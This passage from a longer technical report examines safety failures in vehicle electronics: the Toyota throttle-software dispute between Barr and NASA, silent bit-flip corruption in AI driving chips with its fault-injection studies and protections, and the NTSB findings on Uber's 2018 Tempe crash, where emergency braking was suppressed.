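The remaining safeguard, the monitor chip, ran three "system guards". Barr considered them useless once Task X had died because they had no information about the driver's request. They checked only the last part of the path, from the throttle command to the valve, so they found no fault if the command was 50% and the valve was at 50%. In E-Gas, by contrast, level 2 compares the engine's output with the driver's request.

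The chip also ran a "brake echo check". Its name and its behaviour in tests suggest that it compared the state of the brake switch with the state that the main processor reported back. When Task X died, the reported state froze. If the brake was off at that moment, the reported state stayed "off", so there was a mismatch as soon as the driver braked. The check then cut the throttle and stalled the engine. If the driver was already touching the brake, the reported state stayed "on", and there was no mismatch until the driver lifted their foot completely off the brake, which few drivers in a runaway car would think of doing.

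Toyota could have closed this gap without new parts. Barr proposed an extra rule that would make the monitor chip reset the engine computer if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. At speed, the driver would barely notice the brief drop in engine revolutions. The inputs, outputs and enough spare memory were already available, and he estimated that the change would add no cost per car. Under the conditions in section 1, the monitor had authority over the actuator and an acceptable safe state, but no test that could detect the fault.

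### What the vehicle tests showed

Barr's slides credit the tests he cites to Loudon and Arora, who made tasks die in real Camrys and recorded how the cars responded. In one run, with the cruise control set to 68 mph, the car accelerated for 30 seconds after Task X died and passed 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted. At those speeds, a car covers about a kilometre in 30 seconds. Probably the cruise control had opened the throttle to gain speed and the command then froze at that opening.

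In a second run, at about 45 mph, the driver was braking lightly when the task died. The accelerator no longer had any effect, and no fail-safe acted for more than 30 seconds. Engine power was cut only after the driver fully released the brake.

Barr also tabulated what happened after the death of each of the 24 tasks:

| Response | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None, in at least one vehicle test | 15 | Engine speed; spark timing for each cylinder; the idle task |
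| Reset by the watchdog | 1 | The 1-millisecond task |
| Throttle or engine cut, but only after the driver moved a pedal | 4 | Task X; motor control |
| Engine stalled by another electronic check | 2 | The 8-millisecond task, through the immobilizer |
| Engine stalled because it could not run without the task | 2 | Fuel injection |

The watchdog detected the death of only one of the 24 tasks, which supports Barr's description of it. Fifteen task deaths went undetected, but not all of them would make a car run away. Eight of those tasks each switch the ignition spark on or off for one of the four cylinders, and losing one is more likely to make the engine run roughly than to speed it up. Task X is not among the 15 because the brake echo check responded to its death when the driver's braking changed.

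These experiments show what happens after a task dies, but not how often tasks die in ordinary driving, because the testers killed the tasks themselves. They also couldn't cover every case, because each of the 24 tasks can be alive or dead, which gives more than 16 million (2²⁴) combinations before accounting for speed, throttle position or the driver's reactions.

### NASA's investigation

NHTSA had asked for NASA's help in 2010, after a wave of complaints and recalls. NASA's team began with the 426,911 complaints that NHTSA received about all makes from 2000 to 2010. Reviewers classed 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those concerned Toyotas. The number rose after publicity. It did not rise consistently across Toyota's models when they got the electronic throttle, although one might expect that if the electronics were a major cause.

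The team then chose the 2005 Camry for detailed study and worked down from the system's main functions, asking at each level what could open the throttle by more than 25 degrees without leaving a trouble code. It tested faults on bench simulators and on six cars bought from owners who had complained. It exposed those cars to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, against about 30 in typical certification tests. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened. A signal injected directly into both pedal sensor wires raised engine speed, but the team would not expect a signal of that strength, applied in that way, in normal use.

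The software study ran from mid-April to mid-August 2010. NASA's engineers used three programs to search the source code for common errors. They also used a model checker called Spin, which explores the possible sequences of events in software with many tasks. They compared mathematical models of the throttle functions with real cars, and calculated the longest time that tasks could take to run.

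The NASA team was left with two hypothetical routes to a large throttle opening with no trouble code. The first needed two electrical faults that together imitated a press on the pedal. The team found one of these faults in a car that was the subject of a complaint. A tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that can grow from tin plating, had connected the two pedal sensor signals. With that fault, the throttle could jump and even open fully when the driver pressed the pedal slowly, but it closed when the driver released the pedal. The second fault would have needed a resistance within a narrow range, and the team found no sign of it in the six cars or in the warranty records.

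In the second route, the main processor malfunctions and opens the throttle while fuel injection and ignition keep working, something keeps restarting the watchdog timer, and the monitor chip fails to detect the problem. This closely resembles the failure that Barr later described. NASA searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a way to produce it, found none, and recorded that it could not "engineer a test" for it.

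NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings in the complaints. But it also wrote that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a complex system free of errors, and that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". By NASA's figures, drivers reported unintended acceleration about once in 1.4 billion miles, while Toyota's whole-system testing covered 35 million miles. Testing on that scale would be expected to produce 0.025 events of the kind drivers reported, and fewer still if some of the reports were driver error.

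### Why the two teams disagreed

Barr says NASA's engineers wrongly believed that the main processor's memory had EDAC. Safety Research & Strategies reports his testimony that Toyota had told them so in an email. NASA's appendix on possible faults does list EDAC among the protections against flipped bits. Toyota had also told NASA that the software used 41% of the stack, but Barr calculated 94%. NASA was already concerned about an overflow and might have investigated further if it had been given the higher figure.

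Barr's complaint about mirroring is only partly fair. He says NASA thought Toyota always mirrored its critical variables, but NASA states that mirroring protected a subset of the data. However, NASA also states that the throttle control variables had multiple copies. If Barr is right about the throttle command, NASA was mistaken about the variable that mattered most here.

Both NASA and Toyota relied on the monitor chip as a second line of defence. NASA reported unrestricted access to the source code, but according to Barr, it never received the chip's program. Toyota had not reviewed the program either, and a Toyota manager testified that the company did not receive the code from its supplier.

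A difference in method may have mattered as much as the missing information. To select faults for testing on cars, NASA looked for errors that would persist. It reasoned that a corrupted number would soon disappear because the software recalculates most values at least every 16 milliseconds. But a corrupted throttle command is overwritten only while Task X is running. Once the task dies, the wrong command stays and the fuel cut remains unavailable. NASA treated the fuel cut as a separate barrier in its fault analysis because it acts on the engine differently from the throttle. It noted that a software fault in the main processor could defeat this protection, but it found no such fault.

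None of this proves that Barr was right about what happened in cars on the road. NASA could not demonstrate corruption of the software's internal data, and Barr's tests started with data that had been deliberately corrupted. NASA and Barr agree more than the courtroom dispute suggests. Both accept that a main-processor fault could get past the safeguards, and neither observed one arising by itself in a customer's car.

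### The verdict and the missing record

On 24 October 2013 the jury ordered Toyota to pay $3 million in compensation (Insurance Journal, *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3 Million Verdict*, 2013). It also found "reckless disregard", which Oklahoma requires for punitive damages (Horvitz & Levy, *Oklahoma jury hits Toyota with $3 million in compensatory damages*, 2013). The parties settled confidentially before the jury could set those damages. Toyota said it strongly disagreed with the verdict and would keep defending its products in court (Jalopnik, *Toyota Statement On Bookout Trial*, 2013).

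Toyota said Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Its expert described the software's "layers of protection" and called the brake echo check a designed fail-safe. Barr replied that nobody would design a fail-safe that requires a driver in an emergency to let go of the brake. In August 2013, *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013) reported that Toyota had asked the judge in a separate federal case to exclude Barr's report as an improper new theory of the defect. Two weeks before the Oklahoma verdict, Toyota (2013) announced a win in Los Angeles, where a jury rejected the claim that a 2006 Camry was defective because it lacked a brake override, a function that closes the throttle when the driver brakes. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, because the Los Angeles jury was ruling on a missing feature.

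The plaintiffs' physical evidence included skid marks on the ramp. Their lawyer said the marks showed that Bookout was braking, but according to Safety Research & Strategies, they came from the parking brake. They show that she was trying to stop, but a driver with a foot on the wrong pedal would also be trying to stop. Barr also relied on inspections that had found no mechanical fault, photographs that showed no sign of a floor mat trapping the pedal, and another expert's calculation that the car should have stopped sooner with its throttle closed.

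Barr's own tests raise a difficulty for his account of the crash. If Bookout first braked after Task X had died, the brake echo check should have cut the throttle. So her foot was probably already on the brake when the task died, and she never lifted it completely. But a driver who is braking has normally released the accelerator, so the last throttle command would have been close to idle. Something else must have held the throttle open, such as a cruise control command that had not yet been cancelled or a second corrupted number. Barr answered that many people who pump the brakes don't fully release the pedal, that one corruption event can damage several values, and that the echo check was not completely reliable. These are all possible, but each one makes his proposed sequence less likely.

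The brakes did not depend on the throttle computer. In a test for NASA, a six-cylinder Camry with its throttle open 35 degrees and no power assistance left for the brakes could still slow at 0.25 g from speeds of up to 30 mph if the driver pushed the pedal with about 500 newtons of force. At larger throttle openings, pumping the brakes uses up the vacuum that assists them. A software fault could therefore explain a car that was very hard to stop, particularly from motorway speed, but not complete brake failure.

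This independence is one reason why NHTSA has long attributed many such cases to drivers. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* says that investigators of the Audi 5000 in the 1980s found no combination of faults that would disable the throttle control and the brakes at the same moment without leaving physical evidence, and concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. That reasoning is sound for a car that surges from a standstill when its brakes have reportedly failed, but weaker for a moving car with a software-controlled throttle, where a fault may leave no evidence. The review also notes that NHTSA's defect investigators look for demonstrable safety hazards, and that their work is not designed to explore every way electronics might fail.

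Restarting the engine in Bookout's car would have restarted Task X and erased any evidence that it had died. The 2005 Camry's crash recorder stored no data from before an impact, and NASA noted that no tool could recover the software's state after an incident. Barr told the jury that Task X had more likely than not died, which met the standard of proof in a civil case, but acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. Toyota also had no recording showing Bookout's foot on the accelerator.

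## Memory and chip faults in AI driving computers

In Barr's account of the Toyota crash, one changed bit stopped a program, but in an AI driving computer a changed bit can be dangerous even if every program keeps running. A neural network consists mostly of stored numbers, called weights, which the computer multiplies by data from the cameras. If one weight changes, the network still runs to the end and returns an answer. When hardware produces a wrong result and reports no error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Whether the car detects the hardware fault depends on the protections its designers chose.

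Some of these faults are temporary. *V-ABFT* (2026), a proposal for checking the arithmetic in neural networks, describes how a particle from cosmic rays can release charge in a circuit and flip a stored bit. With smaller transistors, less charge is enough to flip a bit. The chip is undamaged, and rewriting the bit removes the error. Wear or a manufacturing defect can instead leave part of an arithmetic unit permanently faulty.

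### One flipped bit in a distance estimate

Suppose the last step of a network calculates the distance to the car ahead from two intermediate results, 40 and 20, and two weights, 0.75 and 0.5:

distance = 0.75 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 metres

Many AI chips store such numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (a power of two) and seven hold the mantissa (the digits). In this format, the weight 0.75 is 0 01111110 1000000, which stands for +1.5 × 2⁻¹. Flipping exponent bit k, counted from zero at the low end, multiplies or divides the number by 2 to the power 2ᵏ.

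| Bit that flips in the weight 0.75 | New weight | Calculated distance | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.754 | 40.2 m | No noticeable change |
| Lowest exponent bit (k = 0) | 1.5 | 70 m | The car speeds up to close the gap |
| Fourth exponent bit (k = 3) | 0.0029 | 10.1 m | The car brakes hard for no reason |
| Sign bit | −0.75 | −20 m | An impossible distance |
| Highest exponent bit (k = 7) | 2.6 × 10³⁸ | Infinity | A number too large for the format |

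*V-ABFT* rates exponent flips as catastrophic and mantissa flips as minor. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) found a similar pattern in an image generator, where the type of bit affected picture quality more than the number of flips did. In a car, a smaller numerical error can be more dangerous than a larger one, because software can easily reject an infinite distance but may accept a wrong reading of 70 metres, which is an ordinary gap on a motorway.

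None of these flips would trigger the watchdogs in section 2. The processor does two multiplications and one addition whatever the weights are, so it finishes on time, and a watchdog's test questions don't use the corrupted weight.

An error in a weight also lasts, affecting every frame until the computer reloads the network. If a bit flips in the intermediate result 40 instead, the computer overwrites that result when it processes the next camera frame, a fraction of a second later.

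In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) aimed a proton beam at a circuit board running a small image classifier. The laboratory work was for spacecraft, and the board's memory had no error correction. In one block of 100 images, the classifier labelled the first 61 correctly and the other 39 as "bird", although none of the test images showed a bird. The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the process stayed alive, and the system log and power readings looked normal. A memory test had also found nothing, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory and ran before the classifier processed the images.

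Those 39 answers took about 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 25 metres. The sequence ended only because the experiment reloaded the AI accelerator after each block. Seven of the nine faults in the test stopped the workload, which a watchdog can detect. *VAP* (2024), a study of protection for autonomous machines, treats crashes and hangs as the easier problem because a restart can fix them. A proton beam exposes a chip to far more radiation than driving does, so the test can't show how often silent faults would occur in cars.

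### Arithmetic units that give wrong answers

A permanent fault in an arithmetic unit can also affect frame after frame, even if every stored weight is correct. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, studied such faults in a detailed simulation of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large neural networks. They fixed individual logic signals at 0 or 1 and ran 63 small calculations. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption, and about 28,000 in a hang or a reported error.

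Among about 600 million wrong values, 51% were zeros and 48% were other ordinary numbers. Only 1% were infinities or "not a number", the special values that software most often checks for. In the example above, if the multiplication 0.75 × 40 returned zero, the calculated distance would be 10 metres and the car would brake.

Fewer than 40% of the ordinary wrong values in the simulation differed from the right one in a single bit, so testing driving computers by flipping one bit at a time may miss many errors. However, the simulated chip was not a car chip, and the calculations were not driving software.

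### DriveFI's search for dangerous faults

A wrong number becomes a wrong manoeuvre only if the rest of the driving software fails to stop it and the traffic leaves too little room. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, built DriveFI to find the cases where both happen. The tool uses fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and recording the outcome. The team, from the University of Illinois and NVIDIA, ran NVIDIA's DriveAV in three simulated motorway scenarios and Apollo 3.0, open-source software from the Chinese company Baidu, in three simulated urban ones.

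The team first tested random faults by flipping one or two bits in the result of a randomly chosen GPU instruction in 2,400 runs of DriveAV. About 1.9% of these faults silently changed a throttle, brake or steering command, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang. None caused a hazard, defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle ahead or leaving the lane, but the true hazard rate could still be as high as about 1 in 800 (at 95% confidence).

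Jha and colleagues give several reasons for this resilience. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, combines data from several sensors and smooths its outputs, and most of the time nothing is close enough to hit.

They then searched for the exceptions, using a quantity they call the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is above zero without the fault and at or below zero with it. In one example on a motorway, another car cuts in and δ falls from 20 metres to 2. A single fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer stop in time.

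Simulating every combination of Apollo's 41 fault types and 2,400 camera frames per scenario, 98,400 in all, would have taken 615 days. So DriveFI instead used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable in the driving software depends on the others and on their earlier values. For each frame, DriveFI set one variable to a wrong value, predicted the car's motion in the next frame and recalculated δ.

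This search found 561 critical faults in less than four hours. In simulations that took another 54 hours, 460 of them (82%) caused hazards, mostly collisions with a pedestrian. The critical faults were in only 68 of the 7,200 frames, such as those in which a pedestrian first appeared or the car began to brake.

The paper contrasts this with several weeks of random fault injection that found no hazards. But the random GPU faults were in NVIDIA's system, while the 561 critical faults were in Baidu's Apollo. DriveFI also created the critical faults by replacing a whole output, for instance by setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting an obstacle, rather than by flipping bits. A fairer comparison is with random changes to single outputs in Apollo, which also caused no hazards. The 561 faults show where a wrong output would be dangerous, but not how often a hardware fault would produce one.

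DriveFI assumed that error correction protected all memory, so it didn't test corrupted weights. Some of its other results suggest this omission matters. When the team corrupted Apollo's throttle command in 30 consecutive frames, the car didn't have enough time to recover.

### Experiments since DriveFI

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested corrupted weights in openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. They ran it in a simulator, with the car following another vehicle at 35 mph. In each run they flipped two bits in the network's weights, chosen either at random or by a search for the bits that most distorted the predicted path.

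| Choice of bits | Moment of the fault | Runs ending in a forward collision | Runs ending in a side collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0% | 0% |
| Search | Random | 21.5% | 59% |
| Search | When an error would be most dangerous | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of bits mattered much more than the timing. This differs from DriveFI's result, probably because a corrupted weight is still wrong when a dangerous moment arrives. The comparison with random flips is somewhat unfair, though, because the random flips affected only sign bits, while the search could also pick exponent bits.

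The high collision rates come from flipping the worst two bits among billions. Cosmic rays flip bits at random, so these rates describe a worst case for accidental faults. They are more relevant to deliberate corruption, which security researchers also study. Zhao and colleagues include attackers among the possible causes, but their experiment starts with the flips already in place, so it doesn't show that anyone could cause them in a car. They leave tests on a real vehicle to future work.

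There is less evidence from real driving hardware. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier and Orin, small computers for robots and vehicles, connected to a simulated road. They flipped bits in registers, which hold the numbers a processor is working on. Faults in the control software reduced the success rate most, and faults in perception reduced it least. This fits DriveFI's finding that perception was the more resilient part, and it makes sense because a control error passes through little other software before it reaches the actuators.

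Yuan and Kurdahi also tested PilotNet, a simple end-to-end model that steers directly from camera images, but only with missing camera frames. When 10% of the frames were missing, its success rate in sharp bends was about 85%. Their bench results therefore provide little evidence of how bit flips would affect end-to-end driving on such chips.

None of the fault-injection studies described here used a moving car. The simulations and bench tests show that a hardware fault can cause a crash, but how often this happens on real roads remains unknown.

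### What error correction, lockstep and duplication catch

Engineers have four common protections against these faults:

| Protection | How it works | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting code (ECC) memory | Stores extra check bits with each word of data | One flipped bit in a word, which it corrects, or two, which it reports | Wrong results from the arithmetic units; some larger groups of flips |
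| Lockstep | Two processor cores run the same instructions, and a circuit compares their outputs | A fault in either core | Wrong data that both cores read; software errors |
| Duplicate computation | Runs the network twice and compares the answers | A temporary fault in one run; a permanent one if the runs use separate hardware | A corrupted weight that both runs share; errors of judgment |
| Output range check | Rejects impossible values | Infinities and negative distances | Wrong values that look reasonable |

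ECC would repair the flipped weight in the distance example, but it would not detect a wrong product from a faulty multiplier, because the memory would store that product with matching check bits. *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) also notes that ECC in graphics processors protects the memory but not the arithmetic units.

Zhao and colleagues chose double bit flips because these get past the correction in standard ECC memory. That is true only when both flips are in the same word, and the memory still reports an error. If the flips are in different words, ECC corrects both. The collisions they found could therefore happen in a car without ECC, or in one that keeps driving after the memory reports an error it can't repair. A car that responds properly to the report should avoid these collisions.

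Lockstep is the dominant protection for ASIL D processors, according to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026). Arm's *Comparing lock step redundant execution versus split lock technologies* explains that lockstep uses two cores to do the work of one and compares their outputs on every clock cycle. It has worked well for small, predictable processors. But if an unprotected AI accelerator sends a lockstep pair an incorrect distance of 70 metres, both cores will process the same wrong number and their outputs will match.

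Duplicating the accelerator as well takes much more computation. Tung and colleagues put it at twice as much to detect an error and three times as much to correct one, since two different answers don't show which is right. In *Strix*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead propose a separate safeguard for each stage of the accelerator, and report that the network then takes only 4% longer to run.

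Range checks take little computation, but by Tung and colleagues' figures, a check for infinities and "not a number" would catch only about 1% of the wrong values. A check for sudden changes could also catch the jump from 40 to 70 metres, but the true gap can jump in the same way when the car ahead changes lane and reveals another one further on. If the weight was already wrong when the car ahead came into view, there is no jump to detect.

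Other monitors look for unusual behaviour inside the chip. *BARE-AI* (2026) reports that such monitors detected bit flips with more than 97% accuracy in conventional image networks, but only 74% to 93% in transformers, the design behind large language models. This lower accuracy is a concern for driving if carmakers move to transformers.

Memon and colleagues recommend checking the content of the answers. A car could do this by regularly running a stored image with a known answer through the accelerator. It could also recalculate a checksum over the weights. Recovery then has to replace the corrupted data, since restarting a program does not help if it reads the same damaged memory.

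### Tesla's two-chip computer

Tesla duplicated the whole AI chip. Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues presented the design in *Computer and Redundancy Solution for the Full Self-Driving Computer* (2019), a talk at the chip conference Hot Chips. WikiChip's *FSD Chip* describes two identical chips on one board, each with its own power supply, memory, storage and operating system. Both chips receive video from all eight external cameras, but each supply powers half of them, so if one supply fails, the car loses one chip and four of those cameras.

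Each chip makes its own plan for the car's next movement. A safety system with a lockstep processor compares the plans, and the car acts only if they match. According to Cutress's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* (2019), one chip then carries out the action and the other validates it.

Suppose the flipped weight causes one chip to calculate a gap of 70 metres and plan to speed up, while the other calculates 40 metres and plans to hold its speed. Because the plans differ, the car doesn't act on the wrong one. A single chip with a watchdog would have let the car accelerate.

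It is less clear what the car does after the chips disagree. Asked about this at the talk, the speaker said that the frame rate is high and that a dropped frame doesn't affect performance. That works for a fault that is gone by the next frame. But according to WikiChip, each chip loads its network at the start and keeps it in memory while the power is on, so a corrupted weight could make the plans differ in every frame. The chip's memory controller supports ECC, which would correct a single flipped bit if Tesla uses it. If ECC can't correct the fault, the car needs other evidence of which chip is wrong, such as a failed self-test, or it has to hand control to the driver.

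The protection also depends on how Tesla programs the chips. When asked whether the chips share the workload, the speaker said the software team could use them "either way", although safety was the main purpose. If a network were so large that it needed both chips, there would be no second plan to compare with the first.

The current version, AI4, keeps the two-computer layout. *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus*, an article on the fan site TeslaMagz that relays the company's description, says both computers run the same tasks and check each other's results, and that one takes over if the other has an error. A takeover is simple when one computer has crashed, but much harder when both are still producing plans and one of them is wrong.

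Reports about the next versions of Tesla's driving computer conflict. Electrek's *Tesla taped out AI5 chip, Musk says* (2026) stated in April that Tesla had finished the AI5 design and had already put an interim computer, AI4.5, in some Model Y cars. The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* has since reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Tesla scrapped a planned AI4.5 chip. The two articles may be using the name "AI4.5" for different hardware.

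In November 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said AI5 would go to the company's Optimus robots and that cars "will remain at AI4" (Faisal, *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*, 2026). Electrek had reported that Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi would also launch on AI4. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so if its two computers disagree, it must either identify the reliable one or stop safely without identifying it.

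## The Uber crash in Tempe and the disabled emergency brake

A car with two systems that can disagree about the road, such as Tesla's paired computers, needs a rule for which command the brakes follow. In 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars had two systems that could brake for a pedestrian, Uber's own and one built in by Volvo. The cars had no such rule, so Uber had Volvo's system switch off whenever its own was driving. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

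The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The causes inside the car were software that misjudged what the sensors had detected, and design choices that left little to correct the mistake. The faulty command was to keep driving at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when the car should have braked. A separate chip that limits commands, like the one in openpilot, would not have helped, because it can't supply a missing command to brake.

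### From detection to impact

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification and predicted path | Response |
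|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle; no path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object; stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle; stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle; driving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle; stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle; riding along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object; stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
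| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle; in the car's path | Recognizes an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle; in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

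Two errors kept the software from predicting that she would cross the car's lane. First, it needed an object's past positions to work out where the object was going, but discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. After each change, it treated her as a new, stationary object. Second, when a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It had no equivalent rule that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be crossing the road, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

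### One second without braking

Uber's software classified a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. No sound alerted the operator when the delay began.

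Afterwards, the software checked whether it could still prevent the collision without exceeding the same two limits. If it could, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Together, these rules meant that the car would brake hard in few cases. An emergency was by definition a situation that braking within the limits could not resolve, and after another second at nearly full speed the car would need to brake even harder. The second check would therefore fail unless the other road user changed speed or direction, or the software revised its prediction.

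Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's early findings, says Uber reported that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The NTSB's final report instead describes a one-second delay, conditional braking and an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. In this crash, that design had much the same effect as having no emergency braking. The final report also revises the time of first detection from about 6 seconds before impact to 5.6, and the recognition of an emergency from 1.3 seconds to 1.2. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* puts the alert at the same time as the delay, but the final report puts it at the end of the delay.

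Based on a rough estimate from the speeds in the table, removing the one-second delay would have helped only modestly without a higher jerk limit. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognized the emergency. If it had started braking immediately but kept to Uber's limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph, because at 5 m/s³ the braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once.

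The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

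It also blamed Uber for relying on her so heavily. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video of the operators. The agency cited research showing that people detect failures less reliably when an automated system seldom fails. Even an alert at the start of the suppression would have given the operator only 1.2 seconds, and the driver in section 1 needed 1.5 seconds to respond.

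### Two brake systems and no priority rule

Volvo's system, City Safety, warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists, and it was active whenever a person drove the test car. When the operator engaged Uber's system, City Safety switched off automatically, which Volvo had made possible. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons the systems could not run together.

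One was radar interference. A radar measures distance by timing the return of its own signal, and the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. A signal from one could look like an echo to the other, so both systems were highly likely to misread their surroundings. This would have made City Safety less useful as an independent check.

The other was a gap in command arbitration. Volvo had not designed the car's brake module to assign priority if it received braking commands from both City Safety and Uber's system. Suppose City Safety requests full braking for a pedestrian while Uber's computer requests 1 m/s² for a turn. Always following Uber's request would make City Safety useless when it is needed most, while always following the harder request would make the car brake for every false alarm from either system. Engineers would have to find a rule between these two or accept the drawbacks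 of one, and then test it. Autoware's command gate selects one source before any command reaches the brakes, but in Uber's car the two sources would have met only at the brake module. Uber avoided the conflict by disabling City Safety.

The missing priority rule was a reason to disable Volvo's braking but not its warning, which sends no commands to the brakes. The radar problem was the only reason to disable the warning.

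### Volvo's simulations

Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have responded if the driver had done nothing. Its engineers varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle across 20 simulations. In 17 of them, braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulated warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and the braking began 1.4 seconds before it. The braking started only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized an emergency. Most of the difference in outcome came from what each system did next. The warning would have come 2.3 seconds earlier than Uber's alert, while the operator was still looking down.

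The simulation probably overstates how well City Safety would have performed, because it assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Some of its results also exceed the system's stated limits. City Safety could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that. The system could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would have left about 15 mph, whereas some of the simulated impacts were at less than 10 mph.

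However, physical tests support the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British organization, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology. At speeds up to 37 mph, the S90 avoided an adult dummy crossing its path.

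### The case for holding back the brakes

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The classifications in the table make this concern reasonable, since software that reclassifies an object several times in three seconds may well detect many emergencies that don't exist.

The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that a detected hazard is real, M the harm from failing to brake for a real one and F the average harm from braking hard for nothing. If hard braking would prevent the harm, it is the better choice when

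p × M > (1 − p) × F.

If a missed pedestrian is 100 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake when the probability that a detected hazard is real is above about 1%. With 20 false alarms for every real hazard, that probability is nearly 5%, so the car should brake immediately. With 500 false alarms, it is 0.2%, and braking every time would do more harm than good. Waiting can help in the second case, because further checking will rule out many false alarms. But a car at 43 mph covers about 19 metres in a second, so waiting also leaves less distance for braking if the hazard is real.

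The main danger of false braking is a collision from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. This is consistent with Uber's concern, but the total doesn't show how many of those collisions resulted from hard braking, or whether any of the braking was false.

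Drivers of ordinary cars now allege the same problem. In France, eleven motorists have filed a complaint that automatic emergency braking stopped their cars with no obstacle ahead, according to The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over ‘phantom braking’*. One says her Ford Focus braked violently at about 100 km/h on a motorway in August 2025, with her children on board, and veered towards the barrier. *Rupture d'égalité relatif au mode de preuve des freinages fantômes*, Daubié's written question to a French minister, describes a car that reportedly went from 130 km/h to a standstill within seconds in April 2025 and was hit from behind.

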